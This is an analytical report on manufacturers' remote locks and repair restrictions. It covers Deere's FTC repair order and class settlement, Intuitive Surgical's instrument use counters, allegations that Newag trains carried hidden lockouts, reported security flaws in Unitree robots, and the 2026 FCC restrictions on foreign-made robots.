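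### Theft deterrent or threat to the food supply?

Many readers saw the lock as a success. Hackaday's *For Once, The Long Arm Of John Deere Presses The Right Button* (2022) pointed out that farms everywhere suffer from theft, so Deere's built-in kill switch was no surprise. The lock left the looters with much less than they expected, and nobody had to confront armed soldiers.

The episode is weak evidence that locks deter theft, though, because the thieves discovered the lock only after hauling the machines to Chechnya. Future thieves may take the locks into account, but they could still sell a locked machine for parts, as CNN's contact observed, or find someone to break the lock, as the looters were already trying to do with consultants in Russia.

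How much the lock reduces a stolen machine's value depends on how often those consultants can help a thief defeat it. Suppose a stolen combine would sell for $200,000 in working order and $50,000 in parts. If the thief has a one-in-five chance of defeating the lock, the combine is worth $80,000 on average (0.2 × $200,000 + 0.8 × $50,000), so the lock removes 60% of its value. If the chance is one in two, the combine is worth $125,000 on average, and the lock removes less than 40%.

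The Prindle Institute (2022), an ethics centre, contrasts the feel-good version of the Melitopol story with the writer Cory Doctorow's concern about Deere's power to disable machines remotely. In the newsletter Pluralistic (2022), Doctorow argues that Deere's information security is so poor that attackers could disable or corrupt much of the world's farm machinery. They could stop farmers' combines with the same command that stops stolen ones. Planting and harvesting each have to be done within a few weeks, so an attacker who locked thousands of machines at the right time could do lasting damage even if Deere restored them quickly. A government could do the same if it could force Deere to send the command.

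Doctorow describes a vulnerability, not an actual attack, and it is hard to judge how likely an attack is. The lock can hurt thieves and also expose farmers to a larger danger, so both sides can be right. The size of that danger depends on who can send the command. If each owner held the only key to its own machines, Agrotek could still have locked its stolen combines, and an attacker would have to break into farms one at a time. But an owner could lose the key, or looters could force the owner to hand it over. A central lock avoids some of those problems but puts every connected machine at risk from a single break-in.

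### The government's case against Deere

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, sued Deere in January 2025 together with Illinois and Minnesota. Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined soon after. They accused Deere of illegally monopolising repairs that needed its software.

Deere asked the judge, Iain Johnston, to rule in its favour without a trial, arguing that it could not monopolise repairs because independently owned dealers carried them out. Johnston rejected this argument in June 2025, reasoning that Deere controlled who could enter the market by deciding who received the tool, and profited by selling parts. He also found that farmers who knew about the restrictions when they bought a tractor might not have understood how much those restrictions would cost over its lifetime. The ruling found that the government had a valid legal claim but did not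 decide whether Deere had broken the law.

A robot maker might control the repair market by withholding software, even if other companies do the repairs. A customer who signs a rental agreement may also be unable to predict what a repair restriction will cost. This concern is weaker when the rent includes repairs, because the customer then loses working time but doesn't face repair bills.

The case ended in a settlement on 8 July 2026. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had voted against suing in 2025 because the two sides were already negotiating. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), he defends the settlement as real relief for farmers without further years of litigation.

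### What the order requires

The two sides filed their agreement, the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. For ten years, Deere must offer owners and independent repairers the same repair resources that it offers its dealers. The order defines an "Owner" as anyone who "owns or leases" Deere farm equipment in the United States, so a farmer who leases a tractor has the same right to these resources as one who bought it. By contrast, the Spot lease generally bans unauthorised repairs.

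Appendix A lists 27 functions that Deere must provide. These are the ones that bear most directly on whether a machine runs:

| What stops the machine | What the owner or repairer must be able to do | Item |
|---|---|---|
| A fault code | Read the code and clear it | c, d |
| A new ECU without the right software | Replace the unit and install Deere's software on it | j, k |
| A lock | Disable and reset "any electronic lock, immobilizer, or security-related function" for diagnosis, maintenance or repair | f |
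| Limp mode | Restore full operation in connection with a repair | z |
| No connection to Deere | Diagnose and reprogram the machine offline | aa |

Item (f) creates a risk because a tool that removes an immobiliser for a mechanic could also remove it for a thief, so the order limits who can use the tool. Item (a) covers secure logins and a check that the user has authority over the particular machine, and Deere may require an independent repairer to have the owner's consent. These checks preserve much of the protection against theft, but Deere still supplies the software that performs them.

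Offline use matters because many fields have poor reception and a tool that always needs Deere's server would stop working whenever the server went down. Deere has until 31 December 2026 to make offline use possible. The order does not specify how long the tool may stay offline before it has to contact Deere again, so Deere could comply while still requiring frequent check-ins.

Deere must charge "fair and reasonable" prices for the tools, based on seven factors: dealers' costs, Deere's own costs, competitors' prices, what farmers can afford, how Deere distributes the tools, how much people use them, and inflation. The order does not say how to weigh them. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* describes the prices as based on what dealers pay, which is only one of these factors. Freshfields' *FTC’s John Deere Settlement Signals Scrutiny of Aftermarket Repair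 Restrictions* (2026) concludes that the FTC will have discretion to judge Deere's prices if farmers complain.

Deere must make new tools available to farmers once more than half of its American dealer locations have them. Ferguson explains that a tool is no longer experimental at that point. Deere must also tell its dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs. It must report to the FTC every 60 days until it has released all the promised tools, and once a year after that.

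One gap involves engines that Deere buys from another manufacturer, which the order calls only "Company A". Deere cannot release some tools for those engines until Company A agrees, and has promised "reasonable best efforts" to get its approval. Robots also contain parts and software from many suppliers, so the right to repair one may depend on companies the customer has no contract with.

### Has the court approved it?

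There appears to be no public report that Johnston has signed the order. The signature line on the filed copy is blank, and the FTC notes that such an order has the force of law only once the judge approves and signs it. The FTC's case page still listed the case as pending after the settlement. In its report for the quarter that ended on 2 August, Deere (2026) describes the settlement but does not mention court approval.

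Deere has promised to comply with the order while it waits for the court to enter it, so farmers should already have most of the tools. But the ten years don't begin until the court enters the order, and until then the FTC cannot ask the judge to hold Deere in contempt for violating it.

### The $99 million class settlement

The FTC's settlement pays farmers nothing. Compensation comes from a separate class action, which Deere agreed to settle in April 2026 for $99 million. Deere (2026) stressed that the agreement includes no finding of wrongdoing. According to Levine's *John Deere $99M Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026), farmers who have paid Deere's dealers to repair large equipment since January 2018 can claim a share until 31 December 2026. Judge Johnston gave preliminary approval in May, but in September Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026) still described the deal as proposed.

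Critics say the settlement is far too small. Willie Cade, a right-to-repair campaigner, told 404 Media that about $79 million would remain after legal fees. Divided among more than 200,000 farmers, that is roughly $395 each, less than Cade estimates a typical 500-acre farm pays for one dealer visit.

The settlement's defenders argue that farmers will recover an unusually large share of the overcharges caused by Deere's conduct. Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes a report that puts the share between 26% and 53%, compared with 5% to 15% in a typical case. This implies total overcharges of about $190 million to $380 million, or at most about $950 to $1,900 per farmer over eight years.

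Both sets of figures can be right. The payment per farmer is small partly because the estimated overcharge per farmer is small. But American competition law lets a successful plaintiff recover three times its losses, so winning at trial could have brought the farmers between $560 million and $1.1 billion. The $99 million settlement is only about 9% to 18% of that. By settling, the farmers avoided the risk of losing and the wait for a trial. Those who claim will receive more than $395 if many others don't. If only 50,000 claimed, the average payment would be nearly $1,600.

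The overcharge estimate may also omit losses that repair invoices don't show, such as crops lost while a farmer waited for a dealer. Wilson Farms, one of the plaintiffs, filed a 53-page objection partly because it believes the settlement leaves many injuries uncompensated. It also objects that farmers would give up the right to jointly challenge Deere's control of repairs "for a generation".

Deere also promised in the class settlement to provide digital repair tools for ten years. Koenig (2026) reports in *'What're We Doing Here?' Judge Asks FTC After Deere Deal* that Johnston wondered aloud in April whether this made the FTC's case unnecessary. The July order suggests the case was still needed, because the order defines fair prices in more detail and puts government agencies in charge of enforcement. A farmer with a $395 claim has little reason to go to court over the price of a software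 subscription, while the FTC can act for all such farmers.

Farmers may not use the repair tools even when they have access to them. Tsai quotes a Wired report that Deere's new repair software, Operations Center PRO Service, had only about a thousand daily users a year after its launch. Many farmers may not know about it, and others may prefer to let a dealer do the work.

### What the order leaves alone

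The order does not forbid Deere from disabling a tractor remotely, require it to give notice first, or limit the reasons for a lockout. If Deere did lock the combines from Melitopol, it could do the same to machines in the United States without violating the order.

Deere has a financial interest in being able to lock tractors remotely, because it lends money and leases equipment as well as manufacturing it. At the start of August 2026, its financial services division held $7.4 billion of equipment on operating leases and about $49 billion in loans and other financing. The FTC's case was not about debt collection, so the settlement did not need to address whether Deere may lock a tractor over a missed payment.

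A farmer locked out for debt might still try to rely on item (f). The order covers any function without which a machine "will not operate in fully functional condition", and its definition of a repair tool includes one that can "re-activate" equipment. A locked tractor arguably fits both descriptions. Deere would reply that the tractor isn't broken and that item (f) applies only to diagnosis, maintenance and repair. Deere probably has the better argument, because the court must interpret the order to restore competition in repairs, and unlocking a tractor whose owner has missed a payment would do little to restore that competition.

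Reinstalling the software would not remove a lockout function either, because the new copy would include any remote lock Deere had written into it. Item (k) lets farmers load Deere's software, but the order does not entitle them to modify it or replace it with their own.

Deere must give farmers what it gives its dealers, which also limits what farmers can claim. If only Deere's headquarters could lift a certain lock, farmers would have no clear right to that ability. Companies that rent out robots often repair the machines themselves and may have no independent dealers, in which case the same rule would give their customers nothing. To help those customers, a right to repair would have to list the functions they must have, including the power to lift a lock, whether or not the maker gives them to anyone else.

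## Surgical robots and trains: locks that kept out rival repairers

The Californian company Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci, a robot that surgeons steer with hand controls to operate through small cuts. Hospitals now lease most new da Vincis. Intuitive placed 468 in the second quarter of 2026, 254 of them (54%) under operating leases (Intuitive, 2026), compared with 51% in its figures for all of 2025. In about half of the latest leases, the rent depends on how much the hospital uses the robot.

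A hospital that leases or buys a surgical robot from Intuitive must keep buying the instruments that attach to its arms, because each one stops working after a set number of uses. Intuitive says this limit protects patients, while a rival repairer says Intuitive has shut out competition. A similar dispute in Poland concerns trains made by Newag that would not start after a competitor had serviced them.

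### The counter in each instrument

Koh (2026) describes how Intuitive limits the number of uses in *Surgical Instrument Service Company, Inc. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, an opinion for the federal appeals court that covers California. Every instrument, such as scissors or forceps, contains a counter that Intuitive typically sets to ten. The counter drops by one each time the surgical team activates the instrument, however long they use it, and the instrument stops working when the counter reaches zero. Because the counter is in the instrument, Intuitive doesn't have to send a command to the hospital to disable the instrument. The counter works like Spot's expiring licence, except that it measures uses instead of days.

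Intuitive's contracts reinforce the use counter on its instruments. Hospitals may use the da Vinci only with instruments that Intuitive has made or approved. They buy the instruments under a limited licence that expires when the uses run out, and they may not have them repaired or refurbished without Intuitive's approval. A hospital that got an expired instrument working again would be in breach of contract, even if the instrument worked well.

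In 2019 a family-run repair business, Surgical Instrument Service (SIS), learned that another company, Rebotix, could reset the counter. The two companies began offering hospitals refurbished instruments for 40% less than new ones. If a new instrument cost $2,000 for ten uses and a reset added ten more, twenty uses would cost $3,200 instead of $4,000.

SIS served about six hospitals for about six months. When Intuitive found out, it wrote to the hospitals that using instruments beyond the programmed limit was a material breach, and that it might no longer accept their service calls for the robot. All of SIS's customers stopped using the service. Without Intuitive's service, a hospital whose da Vinci broke could soon have had an expensive machine it couldn't use, so Intuitive didn't need to switch anything off.

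A more serious allegation is that Intuitive threatened to disable robots or interrupted operations. Koh's account of the evidence includes the letters but no disabled robot or interrupted operation, and no court appears to have found that either happened.

### Is ten uses a safety limit?

Intuitive attributes the counter to engineering limitations and patient safety. Some limit is reasonable, since surgeons use these instruments inside patients and staff have to sterilise them after every operation. A simple count is also hard for a hospital under financial pressure to dispute. Intuitive asked for clinical proof that Rebotix's service was safe and effective, and neither Rebotix nor SIS responded.

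The evidence for setting the limit at ten uses is much weaker. According to Koh, Intuitive's marketing department set the target number of uses, and the company tested instruments for safety only up to that number. Such tests can show that ten uses are safe, but not that an eleventh is dangerous. One of Intuitive's founding business plans also described recurring revenue from "high margin" instruments that hospitals could reuse only as often as the company allowed.

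Rebotix tested a representative sample of instruments through 29 uses and reported no loss of performance or condition. A smaller sample went through more than 50 uses with no sign of material degradation. These results suggest that instruments don't wear out soon after ten uses, but Rebotix had a commercial interest in them, and such tests can miss rare failures. If 60 instruments all passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 5%. It would take about 3,000 passes without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. The refurbished instruments also caused no known harm during six months in SIS's six hospitals, but that is too short a time to reveal a rare fault.

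Intuitive later approved modified instruments from Rebotix and one other company, which suggests that it does not consider every modified instrument dangerous. But it gave both approvals in settlements after the companies sued, so it may have approved the instruments for reasons unrelated to safety.

The limit is clearly valuable to Intuitive. In October 2025, MedTech Dive cited an analyst who said investors had feared that competition from remanufactured instruments could hurt the company's results. That doesn't prove Intuitive set the limit for profit, since a real safety limit would also increase sales. The evidence as a whole suggests that Intuitive had good reason to set a limit but chose ten without finding out when its instruments become unsafe.

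### What the courts have decided

No court has ruled on whether patients need the limit. The lawsuits are about competition, and in particular about tying, which means using power over one product to make customers buy another. In a 1936 precedent, the US Supreme Court held that it was illegal for IBM to lease its computing machines on the condition that customers use only IBM's punched cards.

SIS's case went to trial in January 2025. Its expert testified that Intuitive had more than 99% of the American market for robots that perform this kind of surgery. Intuitive had over 5,000 robots installed, while its competitors had a few dozen. Before the jury could reach a verdict, the judge decided that SIS also had to prove, among other things, that:

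- hospitals generally did not know about the restrictions when they bought the robot;
- they could not accurately predict its lifetime costs; and
- switching to another robot would be costly.

SIS had presented no evidence on these points, so it accepted judgment against it and appealed.

On 13 August 2026 the appeals court reversed the judgment. It held that SIS did not have to prove these points, because they matter only when the maker faces real competition for the original machine. A hospital that knows all about the restrictions still can't avoid them if there is no other robot to buy. The *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae* supported neither side.

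Most makers of rented robots have competitors, so their customers would usually have to meet the stricter test. A customer whose lease plainly described a repair restriction would find it hard to show that the restriction was not generally known. Disclosing a restriction therefore gives these makers some legal protection, but it protects a near-monopolist like Intuitive much less.

Several cases are still open. The table combines Koh's opinion with the quarterly report that Intuitive filed in July 2026.

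| Who sued Intuitive | Where the case stands |
|---|---|
| SIS | Revived in August 2026 and sent back to the trial court |
| A group of hospitals | Certified as a class action in March 2025; trial set for 14 September 2027 |
| Restore Robotics Repairs, over instruments for the da Vinci X and Xi | Dismissed in November 2025; on appeal, with Restore's final brief filed in July 2026 |
| Rebotix and one other repairer | Settled, with Intuitive's approval for modified instruments |

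In the United States, makers of many medical devices need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell them. In the hospitals' case, Intuitive argued that repairers who reset its instruments needed this clearance too. The judge declined to decide the point in 2024 because the FDA had not formally ruled on it. If clearance were required, repairers would have to prove that their work is safe to a regulator instead of to Intuitive, which competes with them.

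### The trains that would not start

In 2017 Newag delivered 11 of its Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie (Lower Silesian Railways), a regional operator in south-west Poland. In 2021 the operator invited bids for a major overhaul of all 11. Newag bid, but an independent workshop, SPS Mieczkowski, won the contract. This account comes from Newag's *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) ("Are Polish railways safe?"), a paper that defends the company and whose chronology ends in December 2023.

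Mieczkowski had 60 working days to overhaul each train. In April 2022, seven months after signing the contract, it had a train that would not start, and both it and the operator asked Newag for help. Four trains failed this way, according to Railway Technology. RAILTARGET reports that Newag blamed a "safety system", which did not appear in the trains' 20,000 pages of documentation.

That summer, Mieczkowski hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security researchers, to find out what was wrong. The trains were running again in August. On 5 December 2023 the researchers presented their findings at a conference in Warsaw. They reported that the software contained hidden conditions for stopping the trains from running, including the coordinates of workshops belonging to Newag's competitors. Other conditions were supposed to stop a train after someone replaced a part without authorisation, or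 after it had travelled a million kilometres. According to Railway Supply, the group told the conference it was confident that Newag had acted deliberately.

A stop at a million kilometres could have an innocent purpose, such as keeping a train from running past its overhaul, but it would also affect the train just as its operator was choosing who should service it. According to Newag's paper, overhauls of this level are due at about that distance. A list of competitors' workshops is much harder to explain as a safety measure, because entering a particular workshop doesn't change a train's mechanical condition.

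It isn't clear how many trains had these conditions, and no authority appears to have published a count. The operator's contract covered 11, and other regional railways reported similar problems with Newag's trains after the story broke.

### Newag's denial and the lawsuits

Newag denies that it introduced anything to make trains fail or to stop competitors from servicing them. It says that maintenance is only about 5% of its business and that breakdowns would damage its reputation for reliability. This argument about motive is fairly weak, because a company can want a contract that is a small part of its revenue, and Newag did bid for this one. A hidden lock that worked only in competitors' workshops would also damage their reputations more than Newag's, because each failure would look like the competitor's bad workmanship.

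Newag's explanation is that the workshop was not competent to do the job. It says that neither Mieczkowski nor the operator had a licence for the control software or had asked for one, and that the maintenance manual alone is not enough for this kind of overhaul. It also accuses Mieczkowski of fitting unsuitable wheels and brake discs to other trains, and says that a court confirmed the problem with the discs. If so, there was good reason to inspect the workshop's repairs. An inspection would identify a bad repair, but the operator cannot determine whether a train's brakes are safe from the fact that it fails to start without explanation.

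Newag also argues that hacking could have caused faults in the software. Dragon Sector cannot have caused the original failures, because by Newag's own chronology the operator asked for help in April 2022, before the group began its work. Mistakes by the workshop could have caused them, but if the software did contain the coordinates of rival workshops, such mistakes would not explain why.

Mieczkowski paid for Dragon Sector's work, so independent confirmation would be valuable. The best test would be to compare the software on trains that neither Mieczkowski nor Dragon Sector had touched. If those trains had the same conditions, nobody could blame the hackers for them. Newag recommended in March 2023 that owners check the integrity of the control software on all their trains, and says nobody did. It also wants a company with a licence for the software to examine any train that someone has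 tampered with. The operator had no licence, so that company could well be Newag, which would then be checking its own work.

Krechetov and Savenkova report in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* that Newag sued Mieczkowski and Dragon Sector in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, seeking €1.37 million. In July 2024, Mieczkowski was preparing a counterclaim for an apology and for the time the trains had stood idle.

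The authorities have been slow to resolve the dispute. According to Newag, Poland's competition authority declined to open a case in 2022 because it considered the matter a contractual one between the companies. Gizmodo, citing a report by Onet, wrote that Dragon Sector spent more than a year trying to raise the problem with the government before going public, and that the anti-corruption bureau was investigating. Newag had meanwhile reported the tampering to the police and security services, and the Internal Security Agency referred the matter to prosecutors in October 2023. By July 2024 the competition authority had also taken up the case. There appears to be no published judgment or official finding on whether Newag put the conditions into the software.

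### How an outsider could tell the difference

Hospitals knew about Intuitive's limit, so they could budget for new instruments, object to the number of uses allowed or pay someone to test it. If Dragon Sector is right, Lower Silesian Railways could do none of this, because the lock looked like a breakdown and the workshop that had just serviced the train seemed to be at fault. Disclosure makes a lock easier to challenge, but it doesn't show that the lock is there for safety, which was disputed in Intuitive's case.

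A better way to tell is to change one thing at a time. Suppose an inspector has two trains, one sound and one with a known defect, and takes each to the maker's workshop and then to an independent one. A pure safety lock responds only to the defect, and a pure commercial lock responds only to who did the work:

| | Maker's workshop | Independent workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Sound train | Runs under either lock | Runs under a safety lock, stops under a commercial one |
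| Defective train | Stops under a safety lock, runs under a commercial one | Stops under either lock |

If a train in good working order runs in the maker's workshop but not in an independent one, it has a commercial lock, whatever the maker calls it. The location condition that Dragon Sector reported would fail this test. Many locks would give mixed results. For example, a lock that responds to unapproved parts might block both dangerous copies and good ones, so the inspector would need to try several parts of known quality.

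This comparison wouldn't settle the argument about the da Vinci, because the counter stops every instrument after the same number of uses, regardless of who has looked after it. To test a fixed limit, the inspector has to use many instruments until they fail. A limit of ten would be sensible if failures began at the twelfth use, but if they began at the sixtieth, Intuitive would have to explain the large margin.

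How a customer can get the lock lifted also matters. A maker concerned only about safety should be willing to publish the inspection that a repaired machine must pass, and unlock any machine that passes it. Intuitive says it had approved dozens of outside products and services before 2020. SIS replied that these were things like detergents and instrument trays, and Intuitive's president testified that the company had no established process for approving repairs to its instruments by others until November 2022. Koh found this enough for a reasonable jury to conclude that the prospect of approval was illusory, though no jury has decided the point. Under the Deere order, by contrast, owners and repairers get the tools to reset electronic locks themselves.

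All these tests require access to the machine, which its maker can often refuse. Spot's lease generally forbids customers to open the robot, and Newag argues that only a lawful holder of its software may reverse-engineer it. Under that argument, a customer without a licence could not legally check for a hidden lock. An independent laboratory with a legal right to examine the software would solve this problem if it had copies from machines in use. It would need those copies because a maker that can send updates could remove a hidden condition before an inspection and restore it afterwards.

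## Chinese-made robots and the United States import restrictions

A manufacturer's control over its robots can also pass to hackers or to a government that can give the manufacturer orders. Both concerns have centred on China, whose companies dominate the market for humanoids. *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) cites figures from the research firm Omdia showing that around 15,000 humanoids were shipped worldwide in 2025. The Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer. In July 2026 the United States barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from its market, citing security flaws like those researchers had found in Unitree's robots.

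### What researchers found in Unitree's robots

Unitree makes four-legged robots (the Go2, the B2 and the discontinued Go1) and humanoids (the G1 and H1). The robots are popular with security researchers because they are cheap and easy to buy. Unitree's long list of known flaws therefore partly reflects how many people have looked for them.

| Finding | Models | What it made possible | Status in December 2026 |
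|---|---|---|---|
| Undocumented remote-access service (March 2025) | Go1 | Watching through the cameras, controlling the robot, reaching the customer's network | Unitree says it shut the service down in March 2025 |
| Regular reports to outside servers (September 2025) | G1 | Following the robot's condition and activity | No public sign of a change |
| Bluetooth flaw (September 2025) | Go2, B2, G1, H1 | Full control from nearby, and spread from robot to robot | Unitree announced fixes the same month |
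| Weak protection of update files (February 2026) | All models then on sale | Altered software that the robot accepts as genuine | No public confirmation of a fix |
| Bluetooth and cloud flaws (August 2026) | G1 EDU | Full control without a password | Cloud flaw fixed; new firmware reportedly blocks the attack |

Two independent researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, revealed the Go1 service. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a disclosure by AHA!, a hackers' group in Austin, Texas, explains that the service started whenever the robot did and gave Unitree, and anyone else with the right key, complete remote control. The robot's documentation did not mention it. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) adds that outsiders could watch a connected robot's live video without logging in, and that robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been exposed at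 some point. Unitree withdrew the key within days of the full disclosure, but more than 15 months after a first public warning on Twitter.

In TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, Unitree called the problem a vulnerability and denied that it was a backdoor. It blamed hackers for illegally obtaining a key held by an outside cloud company, and said the service was meant to let users operate their robots remotely. It added that a Go1 stays offline unless the customer connects it, and that anyone who logged in to the robot could see the service's files. The last point is weak, because a customer who has never heard of the service has no reason to look for it.

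The data reports are a separate problem because they don't require anyone to break into the robot. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes a G1 that sent data about its physical state and surroundings to servers in China every five minutes without telling its owner. The robot's update service also kept open a connection through which it could receive commands. A related paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), found that the robot captured sound and video internally, but the researchers could not confirm that any of this left the robot. These findings are hard to reconcile with Unitree's assurance that its update servers for overseas robots are outside mainland China, unless the researchers misjudged where the servers were or had a robot set up for the Chinese market.

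Makris and Finisterre also found the Bluetooth flaw of September 2025. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), they contacted Unitree in May and published after it stopped answering in July. An infected robot could take over others within Bluetooth range, so an intruder who compromised one machine in a warehouse could eventually control the whole fleet. Makris was particularly worried about a Go2 that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing, and he said they had ignored his warning. Nine days after publication, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

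More flaws followed, including some in the channels Unitree uses to manage and update its robots. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk listed by the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service let them remotely take over any G1 connected to the internet. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, warns that outsiders could alter Unitree's update files and the robots would still accept them. Boston Dynamics' Spot, by contrast, rejects any software release that lacks the company's valid signature.

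Unitree handled the latest case better. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme gained full control of the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid, from within Bluetooth range. Unitree's cloud service also failed to check whether users owned the robots they were asking about. Unitree fixed this flaw in July 2026, before Laflamme published his findings, and paid him $6,700 in rewards. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that owners still had no confirmed firmware fix when he published on 27 August. Unitree released a firmware fix five days later, but Laflamme has not tested it.

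### Backdoor, careless flaw or maintenance access

A deliberate backdoor is a way into the robot that the maker hides from the customer. A careless flaw is a mistake that lets in people the maker never meant to admit. Maintenance access lets the maker repair and update the robot. Ideally, the customer knows about this access and can close it. Spot's customers, for example, can block the technicians' login at their own firewall.

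The Bluetooth flaws look like carelessness. They give access to anyone nearby, including Unitree's competitors and China's enemies, whereas an intelligence service would presumably want access that only it could use. Unitree also has little need for a backdoor, because it already controls the software updates. The G1's data reports resemble those that Spot sends to Boston Dynamics, but unlike Unitree, Boston Dynamics discloses what it collects and lets some customers turn the reporting off.

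The Go1 service is the hardest to classify. Someone at Unitree installed it deliberately, plausibly for remote operation. The evidence best supports placing it between the categories, as intended remote access that Unitree barely disclosed and badly protected. Makris told Axios that he and Finisterre could not tell whether Unitree had meant to enable surveillance or was guilty of "sloppy architecture, sloppy programming". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China, called the breach intentional, but the published findings do not establish that.

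A security flaw that looks like a mistake could be deliberate, since that appearance would be good cover for a spy. *From Chat Control to Robot Control* (2026) treats hidden access as a backdoor even if the maker presents it as maintenance. That makes sense from the customer's position, because an intruder can do the same damage whatever the maker intended. Intent matters more to a government deciding whether to trust a company at all. There appears to be no public evidence that the Chinese government has used any of these routes into a Unitree robot.

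Robots from American companies have had serious flaws too. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a Spanish government advisory on the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces. An intruder on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it or trigger its emergency stop without a password, and the advisory lists no fix. A permissions flaw in Shark robot vacuums let a researcher use one vacuum to command another until SharkNinja fixed it in July 2026. Of the 255 robot flaws in a new public database, only 127 have confirmed fixes. Still, security varies widely between makers. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, contrasts Spot's reputation as a security benchmark with Unitree's record of flaws that affect entire fleets.

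### The FCC notice of 28 July 2026

Companies need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, to import or sell most electronic devices in the United States. The FCC refuses to approve anything on its Covered List of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. In public notice DA 26-786, the FCC (2026) added all "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list, except those with a Conditional Approval from the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense.

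The notice is based on a determination by a group of government agencies that the White House convened. The agencies reasoned that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt American supply chains and that the robots' network connections create a cybersecurity risk. Hostile actors might use data collected by the robots to spy on Americans, help foreign intelligence services or "remotely commandeer the robots".

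According to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the determination cites the Go1 service, the Bluetooth flaw of September 2025, and a flaw discovered in early 2026 that exposed cameras, microphones and home maps in thousands of household robots. These cases are good evidence that intruders can get into the robots, but none is known to involve a foreign government ordering a manufacturer to use its access.

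Allen, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*, set out which machines the definition covers. The robot must:

- move on the ground and work at a distance from its human operator;
- weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), counting any docking station; and
- have a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote operation.

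Humanoids, robot dogs, mobile warehouse robots and many robot vacuums and lawnmowers fit this definition. It excludes connected cars, trains, drones, surgical robots and robot arms fixed in one place. The restriction applies to new models even if they are rented out rather than sold, because FCC rules count leasing as marketing.

Whether a robot is "foreign-produced" depends on where the robot and its components are made. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a robot is foreign-produced unless its maker manufactures it in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of the total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. A robot built in Ohio from $50,000 of components, of which $35,000 (70%) are American, would therefore be domestic if delivered in 2028 but foreign if delivered in 2029. This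 means American makers can fail the test too. Agility's chairman told the Senate in March that the company assembles all its robots in the United States, but there appears to be no public figure for the American share of the components in its Digit robot.

The restriction applies to new models. In a fact sheet issued the same day, FCC (2026) confirms that customers may keep robots they already have, that shops may continue importing and selling previously approved models, and that federal agencies may still buy any robots they choose. An approved robot with a known flaw can therefore stay on the market, while a safer successor from the same factory needs a Conditional Approval to enter it.

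To get that approval, a maker must disclose its owners, its suppliers, the origin of its software and who is responsible for updating it. It must also present a plan for manufacturing in the United States and report on its progress every quarter. Applications close on 1 January 2028. *FCC Grants First Robotics Ban Exemption to a Robomower Company* (Davis, 2026) reports that the first approvals for robots covered four platforms from the Swedish lawnmower company Husqvarna.

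### Why the FCC let updates continue

The listing alone would have had the dangerous side effect of barring Unitree from sending security fixes to approved robots already working in American warehouses. Since December 2025, FCC rules have prohibited changes to equipment on the Covered List, even equipment the FCC approved before listing it.

The FCC therefore suspended the bar on software updates on the same day as the listing. Its *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. These include security fixes and other updates that keep the robot working, such as those that make it compatible with a new operating system. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* (2026) interprets the waiver as a sign that the FCC recognized robots would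 be easier to attack without updates.

The government thus relies on the same update channel it considers a risk. Unitree released its repair for the G1 EDU five weeks after the listing, and a manufacturer that can send repairs can also use updates to install spyware or lock users out. The waiver does little to separate repairs from harmful updates, because the FCC generally requires no filing for minor changes, which include many security updates. New software can therefore reach the robots without anyone in the government seeing it first.

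The waiver also may not last as long as the robots. A robot bought in December 2027 with a five-year life would work until the end of 2032, almost four years after the waiver's earliest end date. The FCC may well extend the waiver, as it did for drones. Without an extension, a customer would have to either retire a working robot or keep using one whose flaws the maker could no longer fix.

Fixing some flaws requires new hardware, which the waiver does not cover. In October 2026 the FCC allowed hardware changes to a previously approved robot for the first time, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* says Intel received the permission for its factory robots.

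### Protectionism and the American makers' interest

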